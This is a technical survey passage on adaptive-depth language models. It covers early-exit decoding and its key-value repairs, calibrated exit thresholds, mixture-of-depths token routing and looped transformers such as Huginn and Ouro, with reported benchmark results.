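Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) introduced CALM in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. To fill in the missing keys and values, CALM copies the token's vector from the exit layer to each skipped layer and multiplies it by that layer's own key and value matrices. The skipped layer omits its attention and feed-forward network, as *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) explains for a robot controller. Because all the skipped layers receive the same vector, the hardware can compute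 their keys and values at the same time.

The copied vector is only an approximation, because it lacks whatever the skipped layers would have added. To measure the effect of copying alone, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that lets each token exit at the first layer whose top choice matches the full model's, so only the copying could change the text. On news summaries, an eight-layer decoder used an average of 1.53 layers per token and had a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, of 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the exit layer's keys and values directly, instead of computing them with each skipped layer's own matrices, lowered the score to 23.02.

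Copying still requires the processor to load weights from the skipped layers, which is slow when the model doesn't fit in fast memory. *FlexEE* (2026) avoids this by leaving the later layers' caches unchanged after an exit.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compared copying with three other repairs on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model:

- Recomputing saves the token's state at the exit and runs the missing layers when a later token needs them. On long texts this cancels most of the saving.
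- Masking hides the exited token from later tokens at the skipped layers. This harms the text, so tokens have to run more layers to restore accuracy.
- Decreasing exits forbid a token from going deeper than the tokens before it. This was faster than copying, but a hard token late in the text can't get the full stack.

Shen and Zou estimated that exits could make this model 3.3 times as fast, with a 6 per cent loss of accuracy, if the test and the repair took no time. None of the four repairs came close to that speed. Their own method runs the skipped layers as compressed copies with 4-bit weights, which produce the missing keys and values. Across four models, it made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. Compressing the whole model was about 10 per cent faster than this method, though usually less accurate. Much of the gain therefore comes from faster arithmetic, and every token still passes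 through either the full or the compressed version of every layer.

### Early answers as drafts

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined how much computation early exit could save at best in an existing model. They read a prediction from every layer of Llama 1 7B while it completed a Python function. Tokens needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself would save only about a quarter of the computation. The number of layers needed did not always reflect a token's difficulty, since the "for" that opens a loop needed all 32.

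During training, LayerSkip randomly drops layers, most often the last ones, and teaches a single output head to predict text from the vectors at every depth. In Llama 2 7B, this cut the middle layer's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on Wikipedia from 1,900 to 8.1. The final layer's perplexity stayed at 4.3.

Text generated by the lower layers alone was still poor, so LayerSkip uses it only as a draft. In one test, the first 8 layers generated 12 tokens one after another. The other 24 layers then processed all 12 together to get the full model's choice at each position. LayerSkip kept the draft up to the first disagreement, inserted the full model's token there and started the next draft. It accepted 69 per cent of draft tokens and generated summaries 1.86 times as fast, with almost no change in quality. Across tasks and models, generation was 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast.

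Checking also fills in the missing keys and values, since every accepted token has gone through the whole stack. *HiSpec* (2025) adds a middle exit that rejects bad drafts before they reach the top, and the output remains identical to that of ordinary decoding. *SpecBound* (2026) also passes each output token through all the layers. These methods save time by processing several tokens at once, but they no longer run easy tokens through fewer layers.

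The guarantee applies to the model after LayerSkip's training, and that model may be worse than the original. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K fell from 54 to 45 per cent after this training, even with all its layers running.

### What recent models gain

Newer models seem able to skip fewer layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models without special training, using an oracle that compares each layer's scores with the final layer's. They looked for the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing at most about five points of accuracy. On two benchmarks, Llama 2 7B could skip 2 to 5 per cent of its layers, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 4 to 7 per cent. Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and two Qwen models could skip less than 1 per cent.

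Longer training may be part of the reason. As Elhoushi and colleagues increased the amount of pretraining text, predictions from the middle layer got much worse unless they trained that layer to answer. Wei and colleagues saw a similar change over the training of Pythia, a model with public checkpoints. They also rate larger models as more suitable for exits, but they base this on a score for similarity between layers and did not measure speed.

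These figures understate how well exits can work after some training, because Wei and colleagues applied each model's final head directly to intermediate vectors. Kaplan tried the same on a small Qwen model and found that at most 1.4 per cent of the middle layer's choices were acceptable. After he fitted a matrix to convert the vectors into a form the head could use, 61 to 78 per cent were acceptable, so the vectors already contained the information.

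Even with such a matrix, speed gains were modest. On a laptop, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and an exit at half depth ran 1.12 to 1.35 times as fast, with 26 to 60 per cent of tokens exiting early. Even when most tokens exit early, the time saved can be small. In *TIDE* (2026), 99 per cent of generated tokens exited early, but throughput rose by at most 8.1 per cent. All these tests used open models from 2025 or earlier, not today's leading models.

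### Thresholds and guarantees

The right threshold depends on the kind of text. Kaplan required 90 per cent of early tokens to be among the full model's most likely choices. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a threshold of 0.30 met this requirement on arithmetic word problems, and 96 per cent of tokens could exit at half depth. Explanations in Chinese needed a threshold of 0.98, and only 8 per cent of tokens could exit.

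Schuster and colleagues wanted a guarantee for whole texts. The user chooses a measure $D$ of the difference between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1, a tolerance $\delta$ and an allowed probability of failure $\epsilon$. The threshold must then satisfy

$$P\big(E[D(Y_{\text{early}},Y_{\text{full}})]\le\delta\big)\ge1-\epsilon$$

where $Y_{\text{early}}$ and $Y_{\text{full}}$ are the texts with and without exits. The probability refers to the random choice of $n$ prompts used for calibration. Starting from a strict threshold, the procedure generates both texts for every prompt, computes their average difference $\hat{E}$, and lowers the threshold step by step. In the simplest version, a threshold passes if $\hat{E}$ is below $\delta$ and

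$$e^{-2n(\delta-\hat{E})^2}\le\epsilon$$

With 1,000 prompts, $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, a threshold with an average difference of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.007, which is below $\epsilon$, so it passes. A threshold with an average difference of 0.07 has a p-value of 0.17 and fails, because a result that close to the tolerance $\delta$ could be due to chance. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passed, it uses the full model.

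With a tolerance of 0.25, CALM used an average of 2.62 of its 8 layers to write summaries and took about 40 per cent of the usual time. With a tolerance of 0.1, it used 5.73 layers and was 1.41 times as fast as usual, although the decoder performed more than twice as many operations because CALM scored the vocabulary after every layer. The next layer could start before this scoring finished, so the extra operations did not all add to the running time.

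*SAFE-KD* (2026) points out that entropy thresholds like BranchyNet's carry no such guarantee. Calibrating each head, so that its confidence matches how often it is right, is not enough either. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) proves that every head can be calibrated while later heads still fail to improve on earlier ones for some groups of inputs. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) controls the error directly and counts cases where an early answer beats the final one in favor of exiting early, which permits looser thresholds.

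These guarantees concern averages over inputs like those used for calibration, and they are useful only if the measure of error captures the errors that matter. Kaplan's arithmetic problems show that a measure can miss large losses in accuracy. Three models each solved all 60 problems using all their layers. With exits at half depth, they solved 10, 12 and 28 at a threshold of 0.7, and 11, 34 and 40 at 0.85. Both thresholds are much stricter than the 0.30 that had passed the token-by-token test for the smallest model.

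A typical solution had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contained the answer. The rest was predictable wording, so agreement with the full model stayed high even when the numbers were wrong. In this case the exit rule failed to use the full depth for the tokens that needed it. CALM can also calibrate against reference answers, which would expose such errors wherever an answer can be checked.

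Even an ideal exit rule would save computation only on easy inputs. It would add no serial depth for hard ones, which still could not use more layers than the full stack contains. With copied states, a hard token may even get slightly less useful information from earlier tokens, because an entry at layer 20 can come from a vector that only eight layers have processed. The saved computation could allow a taller stack. If 60 per cent of inputs left a 64-layer network at layer 8, and the rest used every layer, the average input would use 30.4 layers. But the designers would have to choose and train all 64 layers in advance, and no input could use more than that.

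## Mixture-of-depths: choosing which tokens a layer processes

A token that exits early skips all the remaining layers. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) proposed letting a token skip one block (a layer's attention and feed-forward network) and rejoin the others at the next. The designers fix in advance how many tokens each block will process, and the network learns to choose which ones.

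### How a block selects its tokens

Each routed block has a router, a learned vector $w$ that turns a token's vector $x_i$ into a single score, $r_i=w^Tx_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the block, and the others keep the vectors they had:

$$x_i'=\begin{cases}x_i+r_i\,f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } k\\ x_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the block's computation, $\tilde{X}$ contains only the selected tokens, and $k$ is the block's capacity. Multiplying the block's output by $r_i$ gives the router a gradient, so training raises a token's score if scaling up that output would reduce the error.

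Suppose a block has a capacity of 2 and receives eight tokens with these scores:

| Token | The | trophy | did | not | fit | in | the | case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only "trophy" and "case" go through the block, which adds 0.7 times its output to the vector for "trophy" and 0.9 times its output to the vector for "case". Inside the block, "case" can attend to "trophy" but not to "fit". The feed-forward network runs on a quarter of the tokens, and attention compares 2 × 2 pairs instead of 8 × 8, a sixteenth of the usual number. These savings are the same for every eight-token text, so array sizes are known in advance, which suits the hardware much better than a workload that changes with the input.

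Raposo and colleagues got the best results by alternating ordinary blocks with routed blocks that processed 12.5 per cent of the tokens (256 of 2,048). Results were worse when they routed every block or had the routed blocks process even fewer tokens. In a 24-block model of this kind, a token goes through 12 to 24 blocks, with an average of 13.5.

The experiments covered models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, trained using $6\times10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. At equal training compute, the best routed models improved on ordinary transformers by up to 1.5 per cent on the training objective. One routed model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, also with 220 million, and ran each training step over 60 per cent faster. Models that selected tokens at random did far worse than ordinary ones, so the learned scores were essential to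 the improvement.

### Later tokens and left-to-right generation

During training the whole text is available, so the router can rank all the tokens. During generation, the model doesn't have the later tokens yet. When it reaches "not" in the example, the top two scores so far belong to "trophy" and "not", so "not" should go through the block. Four tokens later, "case" arrives with a score of 0.9 and pushes "not" out of the top two, but the model has already processed "not".

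Raposo and colleagues tested two solutions. The first adds a term to the training loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above a fixed cutoff and all other scores below it. During generation, the model compares each score with the cutoff instead of ranking the tokens. This method made the model's predictions 0.2 to 0.3 per cent worse. The second solution trains a small separate network to predict from a token's vector whether the token will be in the top $k$, without changing the main training objective. These predictions were soon at least 97 per cent accurate, and switching to them during generation reduced performance only slightly.

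*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) says such predictions may be noisy and unstable. It also discusses ranking the current token against tokens from other texts in the same batch. This uses no future tokens, but the result for one user's text then depends on what other users have sent, which raises privacy concerns. The paper's own method compares each score with a running average of the cutoff.

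### Selection by the layer or by the token

Top-$k$ selection is a form of expert-choice routing. The term comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, that each process only some tokens. In expert-choice routing, each expert processes the tokens with the highest scores for it, whereas in token-choice routing, each token goes wherever its own score is highest, regardless of the other tokens. A mixture-of-depths block is a single expert that tokens can bypass.

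Token-choice routing works unchanged during generation because it doesn't rank tokens against each other. But it doesn't guarantee an even split, and every token could even take the same path. Designers therefore usually add a loss term that penalises imbalance, which can conflict with sending each token down the path that suits it best. Expert-choice routing guarantees the split but needs a substitute for the ranking during generation.

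*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared expert-choice and token-choice routing in models that could apply a shared block up to three times. With the same training compute, the expert-choice model averaged 42.6 per cent on six benchmarks and the token-choice model 40.0. The token-choice routers often failed to balance their load for nearly half of training.

### Adding passes instead of skipping blocks

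Mixture-of-Recursions applies routing to a looped model, so some tokens go through the same weights more times than others. In the expert-choice version with three passes, all tokens take the first pass, the top two thirds take a second, and the top third take a third. A token that drops out cannot return. Tokens take two passes on average, and the saved computation can be used to train on more text.

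With a training budget of $16.5\times10^{18}$ operations, an ordinary model with 315 million parameters, excluding vocabulary vectors, trained on 20 billion tokens and averaged 42.3 per cent on the benchmarks. With the same budget, a two-pass Mixture-of-Recursions model with 167 million parameters trained on 27 billion tokens and averaged 43.1 per cent. When trained on only 20 billion tokens, it averaged 42.9 per cent and used 25 per cent fewer operations than the ordinary model. A four-pass version generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary model, but it predicted text slightly less well, and the timing excluded key-value cache updates.

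Part of this success comes from looping and extra training text, but the learned routing scores also contribute. In three-pass models trained on 10 billion tokens, the loss on held-out text was 2.87 with learned expert-choice routing and 2.93 with random routing, and the benchmark averages were 40.1 and 39.1 per cent respectively.

Dynamic Nested Depth, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DND*, adds passes to a model that someone has already pretrained. After a layer has processed all the tokens, a router gives each one a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Tokens above a threshold go through the same layer again, attending only to one another. The layer then mixes the new vector with the old one:

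$$x=\beta p\,x_{\text{again}}+(1-\beta p)\,x_{\text{once}}$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and the learned number $\beta$ is 0.5, the result is 40 per cent new and 60 per cent old. This is token-choice routing, so the share of repeated tokens could drift. During training, the threshold rises when more than the target 20 per cent of tokens exceed it and falls when fewer do.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model with and without the extra passes:

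| Model | Benchmarks | Average without | Average with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 59.53 | 61.41 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 11 | 45.37 | 47.98 |
| Gemma3-1B | 11 | 47.08 | 49.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17 | 75.70 | 76.57 |

For the largest model, this required about 6 per cent more operations, and the model ran at 92 to 93 per cent of its former speed. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains, because ITT, an earlier method that also repeats selected tokens, raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B by only 0.05 points with the same computation. That model's average score rose from 60.33 to 61.41 when the target for repeated tokens increased from 10 to 20 per cent, but fell to 61.03 at 30 per cent.

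### When routing beats a dense model

A dense model sends every token through every layer. Bae and colleagues compared dense models with three-pass Mixture-of-Recursions models, which had well under half as many parameters outside the vocabulary, at equal training compute. The table gives the loss on held-out text:

| Size of dense model | Dense, $2\times10^{18}$ operations | Routed, $2\times10^{18}$ | Dense, $16.5\times10^{18}$ | Routed, $16.5\times10^{18}$ |
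|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 3.09 | 3.11 | 2.84 | 2.95 |
| 360M | 3.38 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| 730M | 3.72 | 3.33 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| 1.7B | 5.13 | 4.12 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that routed models match or beat dense models at the larger sizes. But with the larger compute budget, the routed model has a lower loss only at 1.7 billion parameters, where the dense model was trained on just three tokens per parameter. The routed model's advantage is largest where the dense model had the least training for its size, probably because each routed pass uses less compute, which let the routed model train on about 1.5 times as much text. On the benchmarks, the routed and dense models were practically tied at 360M and 730M parameters with the larger budget.

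In *X-MoD*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead used routing to store many more parameters than a token uses. In the original mixture-of-depths design, half the layers are dense, so the model can store at most twice as many parameters as the average token uses. X-MoD puts a long run of routed layers between dense ones. If each routed layer takes one token in $K$ and a run contains $AK$ such layers, a token goes through $A$ of them on average. With $K=16$ and $A=3$, the model has 298 layers, but the average token goes through 28, as many as in the dense model.

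At $1.5\times10^{20}$ operations, with 936 million parameters in use per token, the dense model had a loss of 2.635, compared with 2.570 for mixture-of-depths and 2.402 for the 298-layer X-MoD. The average score on six benchmarks was 45.5 per cent for the dense model, 46.8 for mixture-of-depths and 51.8 for X-MoD. The ranking was the same for models with 556 million and 1.65 billion parameters in use. A mixture-of-experts model that stored about as many parameters as X-MoD had a slightly higher loss than X-MoD, at 2.412.

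X-MoD stored 8.24 billion parameters and needed 73 gigabytes of memory per processor in training, compared with 32 for the dense model. It used half as many operations per token, so it trained on twice as much text with the same total number of operations. Because it also processed slightly fewer tokens per second, this training would take about twice as long as the dense model's.

To predict when routing pays off, Dong and colleagues fitted a formula to 109 smaller training runs. For $A=1$ it is

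$$\Delta\approx0.018-\frac{0.935}{N_{\text{act}}^{0.078}}\left[1-\left(\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{N}\right)^{1.195}\right]+\frac{105.2}{L^{0.926}}\left(K^{0.485}-1\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the routed model's loss minus the dense model's at equal compute, $N$ is the number of parameters stored, $N_{\text{act}}$ the number the average token uses, and $L$ the length of the text in tokens. The second term is the gain from extra parameters. The third is a penalty for lost context, because a token in a routed layer can attend to only about $L/K$ tokens.

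For a model with 556 million parameters in use and four dense layers at the start, the formula gives these differences:

| Text length | $K=3$ | $K=8$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 32,768 tokens | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.14 |

On long texts, routing helps whether each layer processes a third, an eighth or a sixteenth of the tokens. On short texts, it makes little difference at a third or an eighth and clearly hurts at a sixteenth. The best $K$ grows by nearly half each time the text length doubles and hardly depends on model size. Raposo and colleagues found gains at 2,048 tokens with a milder design, which has a dense block after every routed one.

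Routing can also do worse than a dense model on long texts if layers keep selecting the same tokens. To prevent this, X-MoD lowers a token's score each time a layer selects it, until the next dense layer resets the count. With $K=16$ and $A=1$, this correction reduced the loss from 2.657 to 2.476, compared with 2.635 for the dense model. It also reduced the overlap between the tokens selected by consecutive layers from 81 to 15 per cent.

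X-MoD's success is therefore weak evidence that hard tokens benefit from greater depth. Its correction works against giving a few tokens many more layers than the rest. Much of the gain seems to come from spreading tokens over a larger set of parameters, as a mixture-of-experts model does. In a control experiment, Dong and colleagues included every token in attention and routed only the feed-forward networks. This version also beat the dense model, with a loss of 2.482.

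### Which tokens get more computation

The most consistent pattern is that tokens receive more processing when the model is less certain about what comes next. In a preliminary analysis, Raposo and colleagues found that tokens which entered more blocks tended to have higher entropy in the model's next-token prediction. Chen and colleagues found the same for tokens that layers processed more than once in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the entropy fell after the extra passes. In one physics question, the earlier layers mostly reprocessed important nouns, and the later ones reprocessed mathematical expressions and key verbs.

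*Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* reports that later layers in its small character-level models used less computation on spaces, punctuation and predictable characters than on characters in the middle of words. This evidence is also only qualitative and comes from a sample passage.

Bae and colleagues suggest that the number of passes reflects a token's importance to the meaning, but their example only partly supports this. "People" and "Drugs" take three passes, yet "and" and a line break take two, while words of moderate importance usually take one.

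An easy token may also be worth processing because a later prediction depends on it. Raposo and colleagues point out that when a token skips a block, later tokens cannot attend to it there. A router's scores therefore do not directly measure how much computation a token needs for its own prediction.

### A shared budget and the choice of depth

With top-$k$ selection, whether a block processes a token depends on the other tokens' scores. In the example, the block skips "not" only because "case" scores higher. The block would process two of the eight tokens whether all eight were easy or hard. The network can therefore shift computation between tokens within a text, but it can't use more computation on a harder text.

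During generation, tokens are selected by a score cutoff instead of by rank, so the number selected can vary, though training keeps it close to the planned share. Across benchmarks that included reasoning, programming and agent tasks, Dynamic Nested Depth repeated between 17.8 and 24.2 per cent of tokens, against a target of 20. Bae and colleagues found that the token budget, $k$, was difficult to change after training because training had pushed their routers' scores so close to 0 or 1.

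The maximum depth for each token is also low. Mixture-of-depths, like early exit, cannot use more than the model's full stack of layers, and Dynamic Nested Depth allows only one repeat per layer. When it is applied to 20 of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, a token gets at most 48 layer passes.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-LoopFormer*, removed the shared budget. Their router assigns each token its own number of loops, up to a maximum set by the user. Tokens in web text averaged 3.69 loops. But the router chooses the number before the first loop, from a vector that contains only the token's identity and position. The word "bank" at a given position therefore gets the same number of loops in every sentence, and the model cannot add loops when a problem proves harder than expected.

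## Looped transformers as language models

Most looped language models run every token through the same number of loops. Mixture-of-Recursions and T-LoopFormer instead use routers that give some tokens more loops than others.

### One block, many passes

Many current designs have three parts. A few opening layers, called the prelude, turn the text into vectors. A core block then runs $T$ times, and a few closing layers, called the coda, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn-3.5B this way:

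$$e=P(x)\qquad s_0\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,T\qquad p=C(s_T)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the prelude, core and coda, and $s_i$ is the latent state after loop $i$. The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. The core receives the prelude's output $e$ again at every loop, which is called input injection. Huginn concatenates $e$ and $s_{i-1}$, then uses a learned matrix to map the result back to the original length.

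Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step. If a block received the input only at the start and settled on the same state from any starting point, it would give the same answer to every input.

Looping saves stored weights but no computation. With layers of equal size, the trade looks like this:

| Model | Layers stored | Serial depth in layers | Compute, in layers run per token |
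|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 layers, looped 8 times | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 32 different layers | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Huginn stores eight layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. With 32 loops of the core, it executes $2+4\times32+2=132$ layers. It has 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion.

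### Reused layers and new layers

The earliest evidence that extra depth can help without new weights came from Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*. Their model loops one block and adds a signal for the loop number to the state each time. When trained jointly on the 20 kinds of bAbI question, an ordinary transformer had an average error of 22.1 per cent, though it overfitted at every size they tried. The Universal Transformer had an error of 0.47 per cent without halting and 0.29 per cent with ACT halting each token separately.

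Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from looping. The halting unit did use more steps on harder questions, averaging 2.3 per token when the question depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. However, halting made the results on machine translation slightly worse.

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of depth from that of the number of weights more cleanly. They trained small transformers to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. A single layer solved none of the sums when run once and 99.6 per cent when looped 12 times, while 12 different layers solved all of them. On artificial school-mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5 per cent when run once, 52.3 with two loops, 69.9 with four and 73.2 with eight, the same score as eight different layers.

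These tasks repeat one simple operation, so they suit shared weights. On ordinary text, adding new layers still works somewhat better than reusing existing ones. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that already pass a high-level state from each token to the next, and added an extra pass through the layers between tokens. The extra pass gave 67 per cent of the benefit of doubling the number of layers in a 16-layer model and 81 per cent in a 20-layer model, with about 48 per cent fewer parameters than the doubled models.

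### Training with a random number of loops

Huginn is trained with a random number of loops for each small batch of text. The average is about 32, but most draws are lower and a few are much higher. This trains the core to produce a usable state at many depths, so a user can choose the number of loops after training.

When the sampled number of loops is large, computing gradients through every loop would take a lot of memory, because training would have to store the intermediate results of all of them. Geiping and colleagues computed gradients through only the last eight loops. The prelude still receives gradients at every training step because its output enters each of those eight loops. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) used the same limit for models averaging 8 or 32 loops, but computed gradients through every loop for models averaging 2 or 4.

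Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that ignoring the earlier loops when computing the gradient does little harm if the state approaches a fixed point, because the path it took there hardly matters. For example, if each loop near the fixed point halves any small change in the state, stopping eight loops back misses only $0.5^8$, or 0.4 per cent, of the total gradient.

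Computing gradients through only the last few loops also seems to push a model towards fixed points. When Huang and colleagues always trained with five loops and computed gradients through all of them, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity by more than 25 per cent. When they computed gradients through only the last two loops, the increase was at most 2 per cent.

Large looped models have been hard to train. In Huginn's first full-scale run, the state became identical for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run worked after Geiping and colleagues lowered the learning rate and restored extra normalisation, which limits the size of the vectors.

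### Putting the input back in

The two Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) work without input injection. They also have no prelude or coda, and run their whole stack of layers four times.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, tested injection in models with 730 million parameters, a prelude and a coda. Injection raised the score on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, from 48.3 to 54.9 per cent, and on the programming test HumanEval+ from 28.7 to 34.2. But it lowered the score on GSM8K from 62.0 to 59.5 and on MATH500, a harder mathematics test, from 32.8 to 29.2. The researchers suggest that repeated injection may pull the state back towards the question when a calculation requires it to move away. Starting from random noise, as Huginn does, brought no consistent benefit.

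In *Closing the Loop* (2026), four versions of injection ended with higher training losses, about 1.90 to 1.91, compared with 1.78 without injection. This may be partly because they injected the original token vectors rather than the output of a prelude.

Orthogonal injection, introduced in Part II, addresses a specific weakness. If the model adds the input $q$ to the carried-over state, the state may already contain something that points the same way as $q$ or the opposite way. Suppose $q=(2,0)$ and the carried-over state is $(-1.5,3)$. Their sum is $(0.5,3)$, so most of the input has cancelled out. Orthogonal injection first removes the part of the state that lies along $q$:

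$$\zeta=\left(I-\frac{qq^T}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\right)\Lambda h+q$$

Here $h$ is the state, and $\Lambda$ shrinks each of its entries before the next loop. In the example, the first entry of the carried-over state becomes zero and the result is $(2,3)$, so the input arrives at full strength. In models of 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, orthogonal injection lowered perplexity by 0.3 to 1.4 per cent compared with the best earlier method. It did not improve mathematics at the largest size, where it scored 51.7 per cent on GSM8K and the earlier method scored 52.9.

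### Sharing keys and values across loops

Looping does not shrink the key-value cache. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, a standard cache stores keys and values for every layer in every loop. Four layers looped eight times therefore need as large a cache as 32 different layers.

One remedy is to keep only the keys and values from each token's last loop and let every loop of later tokens read those. This is more likely to work than copying states in an early-exit network, because all the loops use the same key and value matrices. Huginn reused four cache slots in rotation without scoring lower on a conversation test, although it had not been trained to do this.

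Ouro's results depend on which loop supplies the cache. The smaller model scored 78.92 per cent on GSM8K with all four caches, 78.85 with only the last loop's cache, and 18.73 with only the first loop's. Sharing the last loop's cache worked only while the model was generating text. Sharing a cache while it read the prompt lowered the score by more than ten points. Part II reports that sharing makes Ouro's GSM8K accuracy collapse. A difference in how the tests handled the prompt might explain the disagreement.

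Huang and colleagues argue that sharing the last loop's keys and values works when states come close to fixed points, because those keys and values then resemble the ones the model would otherwise have read. Under sharing, the GSM8K accuracy of their 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with exactly five loops fell from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. Training with a random number of loops prevents this collapse, but leaves less training at the depth at which people will use the model.

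Their compromise is a learned depth prior. The model starts with a probability $p_\phi(r)$ for each number of loops $r$ from 1 to 64, and training adjusts these probabilities to minimise

$$J(\phi)=-E[A\log p_\phi(r)]-\lambda_H H(p_\phi)+\lambda_m\big(E[r]-\bar r\big)^2$$

$A$ is positive when the model predicted text better with the sampled number of loops than the recent average, so the first term makes successful loop counts more likely. The second term favours a wide spread of loop counts, measured by the entropy $H$. The third keeps the average loop count near a target $\bar r$, here five. This prior determines the number of loops only during training, not at test time.

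With a shared cache, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 per cent on GSM8K using Huginn's fixed distribution and 47.9 using the learned one. Without the entropy term it scored 36.5, so the spread of depths mattered far more than learning the distribution. The looped model averaged 60.0 per cent over seven other tests. A model with the same four stored layers run once averaged 51.1. One with twelve different layers, as many as the looped model executes, averaged 61.5 but needed three times the cache.

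### Where extra loops stop helping

Ouro is the most thoroughly trained of the openly released looped models described here. Its two sizes have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, in 24 and 48 layers, and both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training began with eight loops, but the loss became unstable and Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to four. They also made "Thinking" versions, fine-tuned to write out their reasoning. The scores below, in per cent, show what happened when they ran the finished models for fewer or more loops:

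| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench (science problems) | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

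In Ouro, the second loop brings most of the gain, and scores peak at three or four loops. With more loops, knowledge scores fall slightly and scores on long problems fall steeply, perhaps because small errors accumulate over thousands of generated tokens. Ouro's architecture allows any number of loops, but its training limits the useful number to about four.

Huginn, which was trained on 800 billion tokens with varying depth, tolerates far more loops. Its MMLU score rose from 23.3 per cent with 4 loops, about the level of guessing, to 24.9 with 8, 29.2 with 16 and 31.4 with 32. How soon the gains level off depends on the task. On a set of school science questions, they levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Extra loops apparently helped the model use the additional text.

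Ouro's scores look strong for its size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched Qwen3-4B on BBH, at 71.0 per cent each, and beat it on MATH500 by 82.4 to 59.6. But with four loops, it needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. The two models were also trained on different data, and Ouro's included a lot of mathematics, so this comparison cannot show how much looping contributed.

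### Reasoning gains more than recall

When Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens, the looped versions predicted text worse than unlooped models of equal executed depth. They came much closer to the unlooped models on reasoning tests, and sometimes did better. The looped models were relatively weak at questions that depend on memorised facts.

Zhu and colleagues trained small models, with and without loops, to memorise invented biographies. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. In a second task, the models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing intermediate results. On the longest expressions, three layers run once got 11.0 per cent right, the same three layers looped four times got 92.2 per cent, and twelve different layers got 34.8 per cent. Looping thus did not increase how many facts the models could store, but it made learning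 to combine facts much easier.

The comparison in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* shows the same split in larger models trained on the same 336 billion tokens. The three deeper models in this table all execute 112 layers. Neither looped model uses input injection:

| Test | 28 layers, run once | All 28 looped 4 times | Middle 12 of 28 looped 8 times | 112 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
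| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

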